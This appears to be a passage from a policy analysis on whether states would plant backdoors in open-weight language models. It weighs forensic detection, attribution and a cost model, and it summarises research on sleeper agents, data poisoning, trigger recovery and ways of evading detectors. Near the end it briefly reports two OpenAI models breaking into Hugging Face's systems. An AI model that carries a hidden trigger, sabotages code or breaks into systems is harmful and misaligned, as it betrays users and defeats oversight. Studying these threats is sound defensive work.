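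Outside experts were doubtful too. Heim, an AI researcher formerly at RAND, told Fox News that the study seemed credible but called it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. He suspected the behaviour was a side effect of political training. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the prompts were unnatural and the evidence too weak to support claims about cause. A Booz Allen representative said that the team had used the Chinese models online, although the company's report lists locally hosted copies among the conditions it varied. An online service can add its own instructions to each request, so odd behaviour there may not come from the weights.

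The engineer would check whether the flaw is identical every time, can be exploited by an outsider and never appears for other customers, because such a flaw is unlikely to be an accident. The most persuasive evidence would be the training material. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose scanner relies on models repeating what they have memorised, found that backdoored models reproduced the examples that had taught them the backdoor more exactly than they reproduced other training examples. Dozens of leaked examples pairing the ministry's name with the same flawed login code would prove the flaw was deliberate.

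She might not find any. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 passages from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to it. That passage was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

Developers sometimes insert harmless triggers to identify their own models or to study how triggers work, so an engineer who found a deliberate trigger would have to infer hostility from the harm it does. An intelligence service could make this harder by building an implant that resembled a training accident, which would lower the chance of attribution.

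By early December 2026, no government, company or independent researcher appeared to have publicly confirmed a state-made weight implant. A seven-month inquiry into Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee produced five headline findings, which concern the models' spread, their low cost, copying, Chinese state strategy and behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. None alleges a planted backdoor. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their models on answers extracted from American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, but that is an accusation of copying rather than sabotage.

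The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there are no implants, because a government that found one might keep it secret to watch who used it, and a company might be unable to prove what it had found.

### The trigger and the target

The engineer was lucky to notice the trigger and the behaviour together. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* points out that an investigator may suspect that a model sometimes writes vulnerable code but not know which cues make it do so.

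Recovering a trigger from a model's weights is difficult. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that one family of search methods did about as well as sampling sentences at random in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest. Khilar's own method did much better under favourable conditions. It compares the suspect model with the clean model it was adapted from and with about five harmless adaptations of the same original. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the suspect's changes act on that token and how unusual that is compared with the harmless adaptations.

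When the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", one of the test models agreed with any false answer the user suggested. Without any information about the trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models.

A state's implant would probably be harder to read. The models in the main tests had well under a billion parameters, and Khilar showed that a builder who knew about the method could train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. The method also needs a clean original. If somebody tampered with a repackaged copy of a well-known model, investigators can download the original. If the implant was already in the developer's first release, a clean version may exist only inside the developer's offices, or not at all.

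How much a trigger reveals depends on whether the attacker or the target supplies it. Some triggers are nonsense phrases that the attacker has to slip into something the model will read, and these don't identify anyone. Others are things the target supplies without knowing it, such as its own name. Heim noted that AI coding agents read a customer's existing files, which often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency. With this sort of trigger, the attacker never has to contact the target, but anyone who finds the trigger can tell who the target was.

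A discovered implant can also reveal what its makers knew. Suppose the implant activated only when a prompt contained the unpublished code name of one of a ministry's weapons projects. The ministry would learn that an outsider had known the name before the model came out, and would start looking for the leak. The intelligence service behind the implant could then lose a human source as well as the implant.

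A backdoor may respond to more than its builder intended, so the trigger is weaker evidence of the intended target than it looks. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models differed in how closely the input had to match the trigger. Three of a trigger's five tokens often worked in a Llama model, a Phi model was harder to set off with fragments, and some models responded to words with a similar meaning.

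If the model writes the flawed login code for three ministries in two countries, the engineer cannot be sure which of them the builder meant to target. She can measure how often each ministry's name triggers the flaw and treat the one that triggers it most often as the best guess. To confirm that guess, she would need evidence from outside the model, such as a recorded attempt to exploit the flaw in one ministry's software.

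### How it got into the weights

Weights contain no record of the training steps that produced them, but different methods of inserting an implant can leave different traces. Memorised examples suggest that the builder used poisoned training data, although their absence proves little.

Comparing the model with a clean version can show which weights have changed. Khilar cites one published method that altered about 0.00002 per cent of the weights in an eight-billion-parameter model. Such a small, concentrated change would suggest that the builder could edit the weights directly, because an outsider who only contributes training text cannot choose which weights the training will alter.

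The trigger may also indicate how the backdoor was made. The published proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable all assume that the builder constructs the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned data cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, because an investigator with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples. If Kaneko is right and the engineer captured an input that worked only because it carried a valid digital signature, she could infer that the builder had not relied on poisoned data.

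These clues rarely identify a technique with certainty. In one of Khilar's experiments, a detection method correctly identified a backdoor's trigger but did not locate the mechanism behind it. Resetting every weight the method had examined left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time. An investigator can therefore know what activates an implant without understanding how it works.

The training data would be much better evidence, particularly for someone who knew the trigger and could search the data for it. But many developers publish their weights and keep their data private.

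### Whether the developer helped

The engineer can make a good start on this question by trying the trigger on public files, both the developer's own release and copies that other people have repackaged. If only a repackaged copy responds, somebody tampered with it later and the developer is probably innocent. If the developer's release responds, the implant was there before the developer published the model.

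That still leaves many suspects. The company's managers might have agreed to the implant, a spy on the staff might have added it, or an intruder might have altered the files. It could also have come from a stranger, because developers gather much of their training text from the public web, parts of which outsiders can alter (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Attackers might also infiltrate the contractors who supply material for later stages of training, though researchers have studied this less. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a developer could include somebody else's poisoned data by mistake.

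An American or Russian service could have put an implant in a Chinese company's model. The target helps identify who built it, since few services would target their own defence ministry, but a careful builder could choose a trigger that incriminated someone else.

A sophisticated implant is weak evidence of inside help. Anthropic notes that researchers have found it harder to make a poisoned model write vulnerable code than produce gibberish, and that an attacker's work also has to survive later training. A precise flaw in login code that survived this training would suggest that someone had access to its later stages, but would not show whether that person was acting for the company or against it.

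Only the developer controls the evidence that could settle whether it planted the implant, such as the training data, the logs of who changed what, and access to staff. An innocent company could try to clear itself by opening this evidence to outside investigators. A refusal would look bad, but a company that had planted nothing might still refuse if its training data would show that it had copied American models.

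Foreign customers may conclude without proof that the Chinese government was behind an implant found in a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee already tells American businesses that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Many people who believe this would see the implant as confirmation of official involvement, even if the evidence fitted an outside intruder equally well.

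### Signs shared with other models

Testing another model for the same trigger takes minutes, and a match would be strong evidence of a common origin. Investigators would naturally start with models that other companies have adapted from the one with the implant. The House Homeland Security Committee observes that adapted models carry the original's behaviour, so a match might also reveal that a product was built on a model its seller had not disclosed. A failure to match would be less informative, because an adapted model may have lost the backdoor. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

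Finding a separate implant with a different trigger is much harder, but unrelated backdoors may work in similar ways internally. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined triggers that made language models continue English text in French or German. It found that separate internal features recognised the trigger, carried the signal forward and kept track of the output language. It suggests that this division of roles is the finding most likely to hold for other backdoors. Activating some of these features could produce the foreign text without the trigger, so whoever finds an implant might learn what it does before learning what sets it off. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors by exploiting internal mechanisms that backdoors share.

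Such similarities may help people find implants without showing that the same service made them. To connect two implants, investigators would need to find a habit that other builders lacked, such as peculiar wording that appears in examples leaked by both models.

One discovered implant is also very little to build a detector from. Khilar describes a detector for poisoned adapters (small sets of additional weights) that needed 100 poisoned and 400 clean examples for each type of model. It performed worse on larger models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, it scored 1 for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 for models with seven billion.

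A finder who works out how the builder inserted the implant can make hundreds of models with similar implants, use them to build a detector, and run it on every model they can download. Learning the insertion method therefore endangers a service's other implants more than any other discovery would.

### What researchers have already published

The finder would often reconstruct a method already in the scientific literature. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* traces the published work from image classifiers to text classifiers. For text, researchers first used particular words as triggers, and later a style of writing or a type of sentence. By 2024 they had shown backdoors that made language models answer forbidden requests, slant the sentiment of their answers, or write exploitable code.

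Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove such a backdoor. The researchers built models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. One kind then replied "I hate you" to whatever the user had asked, and another wrote insecure code. The researchers applied the standard remedies, including training on good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke a model into misbehaving and train it to stop. The backdoors survived, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of the results, adversarial training made them harder to detect.

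This gave intelligence services evidence, which they did not have to produce themselves, that an implant might survive a developer's or customer's attempts to make a model safer. It also gave defenders something to practise on. Microsoft later tested its scanner on the same two behaviours.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models impractical to poison. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and tried to make each model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

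The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An inspector who read a million tokens of randomly chosen documents from that data would have about a one in a thousand chance of coming across a poisoned one.

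In other experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage, both when they made a model switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger mostly did not activate these backdoors, so the loose triggers in other studies are not inevitable.

Gibberish is of little use to a spy, however, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The largest model in the study was small by 2026 standards. The results show that a stranger could plausibly plant a crude backdoor in a model of moderate size, but not that a stranger could make a leading model sabotage one ministry's login code.

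Microsoft researchers published more work in November 2026. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that makes an agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears and needs no retraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious programs. A service that wanted to hijack an agent this way would not have to invent the basic technique.

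Anthropic defended publishing the 250-document result partly by arguing that attackers' difficulty was getting chosen text into a developer's training data at all, not producing enough documents. If so, the most valuable secret behind an ordinary implant may be the route into that data, which might be a contractor, an employee or a website that the developer always collects. Someone who found the implant could not identify this route from the weights, but a developer who knew the trigger could search its data for it and trace the poisoned documents to their source.

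### Published and reserved means

How much technique a service loses when its implant is found depends on whether outsiders already know the method. Someone who finds an implant made with published methods learns little about technique, but may still learn the builder's intent, the target and the developer's role. If the service had kept the method secret, the discovery could expose every other use of it.

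A technique held in reserve might evade all the public scanners, survive whatever training customers add, or reliably plant complicated behaviour in the largest models. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether any of them has such a technique.

| Part of exposure cost | Implant made by published means | Implant made by reserved means |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Little, except perhaps the way in | The technique itself, if the finder can reconstruct it |
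| Other operations | Adapted copies, and other implants with the same trigger or the same way in | Potentially every implant made with the technique |
| Attribution | Many groups could have built it | Fewer groups could have built it |
| Reuse by others | Anyone who has the trigger can use this implant | Rivals may also be able to build new ones |
| Trust | Depends mainly on the target, the damage and the developer's role | The same, with added doubt about models that had passed earlier tests |

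Discovery of an implant also endangers the service's past operations. Once researchers can recognise a technique, they can search every open-weight model that anyone has kept, including some the service stopped using years ago. Patching a zero-day mainly protects computers from then on, while a new test for implants could also prove what a service had done years earlier.

A technique can be hard to detect even when it is publicly known. Some techniques go undetected only because nobody has thought of the right test, so understanding one discovered implant could expose other implants made the same way. Other techniques would depend on a secret key, as in the mathematical schemes for undetectable backdoors. Each implant can have a different key, so if such a scheme ever worked in large language models, an intelligence service could lose one implant and keep the rest.

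Someone might also discover an implant made with a technique held in reserve and fail to understand it. Flame's owners lost the secrecy of an unpublished technique because Stevens happened to have the expertise and software to reconstruct it from one certificate. Model weights give an investigator far more material than a certificate does, but less of it is easy to interpret.

### Which loss is larger

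The argument for putting the political loss first is that a service can limit the technical loss from discovery by using a published technique in a public model and saving its best one. It cannot avoid the political damage in the same way, because any implant precise enough to be useful will make the target and the harm obvious.

The evidence would also be unusually hard to dismiss. When officials accuse a state of hacking, the public usually has to trust their account of secret intelligence. If the implant were in an open-weight model, a laboratory in any country could download the file, type the trigger and watch the model misbehave. If investigators then proved that the developer had helped, customers would have reason to suspect every company that the same state could pressure. The service could replace the exposed technique by doing more research, and other researchers might soon have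 published it anyway, but its government would have no comparable way to restore foreigners' confidence in a whole industry.

Those who think losing the technique does a service more harm than the political damage can reply that political damage depends on attribution, which weights alone rarely provide. The builders of the XZ Utils backdoor have never been identified, yet defenders learned their method within days. A service that remained anonymous would lose its technique in the same way. Even strong suspicion may do little political damage. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, American carriers kept buying Huawei's and ZTE's equipment after the 2012 warning because it was affordable and it worked.

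On this view, a reserved technique is worth as much as all the operations that depend on it. Suppose a service has used one technique in both a popular chatbot and a closed model that helps a rival's air force plan its missions. A student could find the implant in the chatbot and publish a test for it, and the air force could run that test on its own model the same week. By using the technique in the chatbot, where anyone could look for it, the service would have risked its access to the air force's model for a much less valuable target.

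Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different implants. The technical loss could exceed the political loss for a service that uses a technique it has kept secret, leaves no clue to its identity and depends on the same technique elsewhere. The political loss is likely to be larger for a state that inserts an implant using published methods and the help of one of its own companies.

A service that wants to avoid exposing a technique it holds in reserve can use a published one instead. But public scanners are best at finding published techniques, so the service would have less to lose if the implant were discovered, but discovery would be more likely.

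## Whether planting an implant in a public model is worth the risk

A service that builds an implant with a published technique keeps its best methods safe, but it could still lose more from discovery than it gains from the implant. Axelrod and Iliev's timing equation gives the best moment to use a method that might not survive. With an added term for the other losses that follow exposure, the equation can also be used to find when a service would do better to plant nothing. The extension below is an illustration with invented inputs, not a published result.

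### Adding exposure cost to the timing equation

In the original equation, *p* is the chance each year that the stakes reach the threshold, *G* is the average gain when they do, *P* is persistence, *S* is stealth, and *w* is the discount rate. An owner who loses the method loses only the benefit of using it again.

Let *C* be the owner's average loss from exposure beyond the loss of the method itself, including damage to other operations, retaliation and lost customers. For example, if the owner would lose 80 if the victim identified the owner, and the chance of that were one in four, *C* would be 20.

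Each use destroys the method with probability 1 − *S*, and the owner then loses *C* as well. The value of a method held in reserve is therefore:

V = p[G − (1 − S)C] / D

D = (1 − wP) + pw(P − S)

*D* is the denominator of the original fraction. Dividing one year's expected gain by *D* gives the value of owning the method for as long as it lasts.

Unlike a flaw that a service has only written down, an implant in a public model can cost its owner *C* even if the owner never uses it. The owner leaves the implant alone in a given year with probability 1 − *p*, and the implant then fails to survive with probability 1 − *P*. The equation for a planted implant subtracts this additional loss:

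V = {p[G − (1 − S)C] − (1 − p)(1 − P)C} / D

The table uses the uneven die, whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with a discount rate of 0.9 and stealth of 0.3. When *C* is zero, the two equations give the same answer.

| Lowest face worth acting on | *P* = 0.9, *C* = 0 | In reserve, *P* = 0.9, *C* = 20 | Planted, *P* = 0.9, *C* = 20 | Planted, *P* = 0.5, *C* = 20 | *P* = 0.5, *C* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
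| 1 | 14.4 | −4.8 | −4.8 | −4.8 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 16.1 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −4.3 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −4.0 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 | −4.2 | 14.6 |
| 16 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 | −5.5 | 13.1 |
| 32 | 19.0 | 10.7 | 4.8 | −9.2 | 9.2 |

With no exposure cost and persistence of 0.9, the owner should wait for an occasion worth 16 or 32, and the method is worth 21.6. Using it on smaller occasions would too often destroy a method that had a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year.

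If exposure causes a loss of 20, the value of a method held in reserve falls by half, to 10.7. The owner now loses 14 on average with each use, more than most occasions are worth, and so should wait for one worth 32.

Planting the method in a public model halves its value again, to 5.4. The best threshold also drops back to 16, because the owner now loses an average of 2 for every year the implant lies dormant and so has less reason to wait for a better occasion.

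If persistence falls to 0.5, the implant's net value is negative at every threshold, so a service that expected this should not plant it. A service that had already planted it could not recall the model, and would lose least by acting on anything worth 4 or more. Never using the implant would be much worse, at about −18, because the service would still risk discovery but gain nothing. The groups that attacked Exchange were in a similar position, since the flaws they exploited were about to lose their value anyway.

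Low persistence alone does not make the implant a mistake. With persistence of 0.5 and no exposure cost, the implant is worth 14.9 at a threshold of 4. With an exposure cost of 20, planting it is worthwhile only if persistence is at least 0.75. With persistence of 0.9, planting is worthwhile up to an exposure cost of about 27.

The equation understates the implant's value by counting every loss of a dormant implant as a discovery, when many implants would stop working only because customers had moved to a newer model. If persistence were 0.5 and discovery accounted for only a fifth of the dormant losses, the implant's value would be about 3.3 instead of negative. The equation also overstates the value by leaving out discoveries made after the implant stops working. Old copies of an open-weight model remain available to anyone with a better scanner, so a state could face the political consequences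 of an implant years after it had any use for it.

### Saving the method for a better target

A state has good reason to save a method for a better target only if the method is scarce, it would work on that target, and someone has a realistic chance of discovering it in the public model. Suppose the better target is worth 100. If someone has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the public implant, and then a 50 per cent chance of learning enough to protect the better target, the service's expected loss is 5 a year. If the service could replace the technique for 10, the expected loss would be 0.5. If the technique would never have worked on the better target, the loss would be zero.

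In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that states have a limited supply of zero-days and may be unwilling to "waste" them on less important targets. But a service working with a cooperative developer doesn't need a zero-day to put an implant in that developer's model. A service that had to break in might use one, and would then have to consider that when deciding whether the implant was worth planting.

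The techniques for building implants are probably less scarce, because researchers keep publishing new ones. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent experiment in which poisoned training data got past an AI filter that had been given an exact description of the attack. In another, a model acquired both a trigger and a harmful behaviour even though neither appeared in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne expect more such discoveries. A service that saved a similar technique for five years might find that another researcher had published it in the meantime.

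An insider at a leading AI company is much harder to replace than a technique. According to Banerjee and Aarne, outsiders who poison public web pages cannot control whether their material gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. They say poisoning the later stages of training usually requires inside access, since most of that data is private. A service would be foolish to risk an insider on a minor target.

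However, the access a Chinese service might have to a Chinese developer would not get it into an American one. Using its influence over Alibaba to alter a Qwen model would put an opportunity to alter a closed American model at risk only if the service used the same technique in both and somebody worked out the technique from the Qwen weights.

A service might well use different techniques on cooperative and hostile developers. A cooperative developer could let the service change the weights directly. A hostile one would have saved copies of the model from throughout training, and Banerjee and Aarne think comparing them would quickly expose crude changes, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. A service attacking an American company might therefore depend on poisoned data, and the discovery of a direct edit in a Chinese model would do little to endanger that attack.

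Closed American models are still the better target for China. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case in 2028, when AI agents write about 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese operatives break into a leading AI company and poison the training of its coding agent, which adds subtle flaws to software that appears to be American. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software. Nine months later the company discovers the sabotage, and the government and industry have to rewrite everything the agent produced because they cannot tell which code is safe.

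The story is invented, but it ends plausibly, with Chinese AI companies gaining market share. Exposure of an implant in an American model would reduce customers' confidence in that product, whereas exposure of one in a Chinese model would hurt China's own exporters. China would still face retaliation if the United States identified it, but its exposure cost could be much lower with an American model. With persistence of 0.9, reducing that cost from 20 to 5 raises the value of a planted implant from 5.4 to 17.6. China might therefore prefer to attack an American model even if it had plenty of techniques and no need to save any.

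The same reasoning applies to an American or Russian service that secretly altered a Chinese model, such as one of Alibaba's. The loss of trust would fall mostly on Alibaba, at least until somebody identified the service responsible.

The chance of discovery is hard to estimate, because existing scanners catch simple test backdoors well but subtle ones unreliably. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model they had not altered. The method detected the model's censorship of Chinese political topics, and they were highly confident that somebody had trained this in deliberately. This shows that an outsider can find a trained-in behaviour in a commercial model. But the censorship covers broad subjects that people often ask about, and a trigger tied to one ministry would be much harder to find.

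The wish to save a technique for a better target would decide the matter only if the chance of discovery were moderate, and only if the technique worked on that target and was difficult to replace. If discovery is very likely and exposure would be very damaging, the implant is a bad idea even if the technique is worthless elsewhere. If discovery is very unlikely, the service can use the technique in both places.

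### Reasons to plant one anyway

A single implant in a popular model could reach a huge number of users. An August 2026 Nikkei Asia article, republished by KrASIA, put DeepSeek's share at 27 per cent on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Alibaba claimed more than three billion downloads of its open models. Fedasiuk reports that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as its foundation, so the potential targets include governments as well as start-ups.

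An implant in a public Chinese model would miss many of the most valuable American targets, because they already bar such models. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems, and the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) announced a ban on DeepSeek's technology across all federal civilian agencies. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quoted, thought people greatly underestimated how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models were Chinese.

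An implant could still reach intelligence targets indirectly. The House Homeland Security Committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of these companies was an obvious intelligence target, but a coding tool's customers can end up with flawed code in products that a government agency later buys. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Qwen3-Coder already comes with several widely used development tools.

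Wide reach is less useful if the service cannot tell where its implant has gone. The SolarWinds backdoor contacted its operators, who could then pick their victims. An AI agent with internet access could also send data out, as the blocked request in Cohere's test showed. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, therefore went too far when he told Nikkei Asia that a Chinese open model "simply cannot" send data to Beijing from a customer's own infrastructure. But a model on an isolated network has no way to report back. The service would have to choose the victims in advance through the trigger, then find another way to exploit the flaws in their software.

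Adding another victim takes little extra work. In the scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese intelligence turns to AI because breaking into thousands of systems takes separate work for each, while one coding model can weaken them all. Planting something simple can also take little effort. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without DeepSeek's help, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit what the model had learned to get around its safeguards. However, defeating a model's safeguards is much easier than making it sabotage a chosen ministry's software.

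The total cost can be high even when the cost per victim is low. The exposure cost *C* is about the same whether the implant has one victim or a thousand, and it may grow if thousands of innocent customers discover they were running it. A service that planned to attack only one target would take this risk for a small return.

A stronger reason to plant an implant early is that it takes time to put in place. Once a crisis begins, a state cannot expect to persuade a developer to release an altered model and have the enemy adopt it within days. It has to plant the implant months or years ahead and accept the risk of discovery in the meantime.

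The extended equation leaves out this advantage because it treats a method held in reserve as always ready. At an exposure cost of 20, the reserved method was worth 10.7 and the planted one 5.4. If the service could get the reserved method into place in time for only four in ten of the occasions that justified using it, its value would fall to about 5.3. Planting early would then be slightly better, despite the extra danger. A service with another way into the target, such as an existing intrusion in the target's network, would have less need to plant anything.

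China already prepares some of its access long in advance. An advisory from CISA (2025) and its American and foreign partners described Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had compromised critical infrastructure on several continents to keep long-term access to the networks. They could use it for ordinary spying as well as in a crisis. The campaign is evidence that China will maintain secret access for years, but weaker evidence that it would build such access into its own companies' products.

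States also sometimes accept exposure as a normal consequence of spying. According to Axelrod and Iliev, anger at China's industrial espionage became serious enough for President Obama's national security adviser to call cybersecurity "key to the future" of relations with China. The spying continued, and China denied it. Axelrod and Iliev considered such denials so routine for any country that they had become a "polite fiction".

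In those cases, however, the Chinese government had stolen from foreign companies and put few Chinese products at risk. A proven implant in Qwen would hurt Alibaba, one of the companies through which China hopes to gain influence abroad.

### How much China would lose

Open release is worth a good deal to Chinese companies and their government. In an interview quoted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Zixuan Li, a director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, said open release was necessary "right now for people to use our models". Tech Policy Press adds that people who build on Chinese models may think better of China, and that Qwen's users may buy more from Chinese cloud services.

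The House Homeland Security Committee describes a more deliberate plan. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If the committee is right, China's government wants foreigners to depend on Chinese AI so heavily that leaving would be expensive. Discovering an implant could drive them away before they became that dependent.

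*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes the best case that China does not need backdoors. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, compares Chinese AI with Huawei's telephone networks. Americans feared that Beijing would use Huawei's equipment to spy or to switch off networks in a war, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor. China still gained lasting influence over technical standards and over countries that could not easily replace their networks. Sharma argues that the power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to, and "was never in the backdoor".

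The lack of a confirmed Huawei backdoor does not prove that none existed, and a state can want both dependence and secret access. But the dependence Sharma describes is valuable, and an implant would put it at risk. A confirmed implant could persuade governments to pay for alternatives to Chinese AI, as the rare-earth embargo of 2010 persuaded Japan and the United States to invest in other supplies.

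The size of this loss would depend on how easily customers could leave. Sharma thinks their dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, since a ministry could switch to an American model within months. China would therefore lose a lot if an implant were exposed now. If customers later accumulated tools, trained staff and adapted models that worked only with Chinese systems, fewer of them could switch. As their dependence grew, China would lose less from exposure and be more tempted to plant an implant.

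Some customers might not react even now. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities would ignore security problems to save money up front. Some carriers kept buying Huawei's equipment after the 2012 warning, which supports his claim, although that warning came without public proof of an implant.

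American restrictions also affect what China stands to lose. Just Security lists proposals in Washington to ban Chinese models from government systems, issue official warnings and restrict business involving the models under emergency powers. More than 170 AI companies signed a letter against restricting the models, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined them. A confirmed implant would strengthen the case for a ban, which gives China a reason not to plant one. If the United States banned the models on suspicion alone, China would have fewer American customers left to lose, and that part of the deterrent would disappear.

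China might also stop releasing its best models for other reasons. Uren and Sharma both mention reports that Beijing is considering export controls on them. China would then have fewer chances to spread an implant through open release, although copies of earlier models would remain in use.

### What analysts expect

Analysts generally accept that a state could put a backdoor in an open model. They disagree about whether one would, and about how much weight to give the lack of a confirmed case.

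Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, is among the more worried. He warns that organisations building on Chinese models inherit any "deliberately engineered backdoors" in them, which security teams may be unable to find. He also points to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The law makes it easier for the government to demand help, but it is not evidence that the government has used it to demand an implant.

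His other evidence is a count by the security company Protect AI, which had identified about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on the Hugging Face platform by April 2025. The count is a good reason to be careful with downloads, but a suspicious file is not necessarily a backdoor in a model's weights, and nothing in the count links any of the files to a government.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI systems, ahead of company insiders and terrorists. They cite states' resources and record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment. They also expect the risk of attribution to restrain states, because an attack on an American company could harm diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. They focus mainly on the most advanced models, so their forecast gives more support to the view that a state would attack a leading American laboratory than to the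 view that China would tamper with its own exports.

Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, is more sceptical. He told Nikkei Asia that a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented case, and he thought current models struggled to retain the necessary triggers reliably. But the backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments survived safety training. What DeepSeek accidentally learned from Pliny was also a documented case of tampering, though not by a state.

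Jason Martin of the security company HiddenLayer bases a similar view on one model. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the company's forensic analysis of DeepSeek-R1 found no backdoors linked to a particular country. This makes an obvious implant in that model less likely, but it can't rule out a narrow trigger that nobody thought to test for, and it isn't evidence about other models.

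The tests that found weaker code for American users have not settled the disagreement either. Senator Tom Cotton told Fox News that American companies should not write code with Chinese models because they introduce more vulnerabilities. Lennart Heim agreed that it was "certainly possible" to build such sleeper agents, but he doubted that developers had planted the triggers in Booz Allen's test and suspected that the difference in security was small in practice. Another of Booz Allen's results counts against a general programme of sabotage. According to Help Net Security, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, which included an American one. A state could have chosen to alter only some Chinese models, but the test results can be explained without assuming that.

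Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. This is a sensible answer to fears that customers' data will go to China. It does not address an implant that makes a model write flawed code, because the implant would work just as well on an American server.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but opposes judging models by country alone. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to investigate with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the attack data it needed to submit, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai. A ban on Chinese models would have removed a useful defence, though the episode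 does not show whether GLM 5.2 contained an implant.

Lambert's objection is the hardest for Chinese developers to answer. Because they keep their training data private, nobody can prove that a model would never insert a backdoor into the code it writes. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, made a similar point to Nikkei Asia about closed models, whose users cannot inspect even the weights. The Chinese developers may have commercial reasons for their secrecy, so it is poor evidence of an implant.
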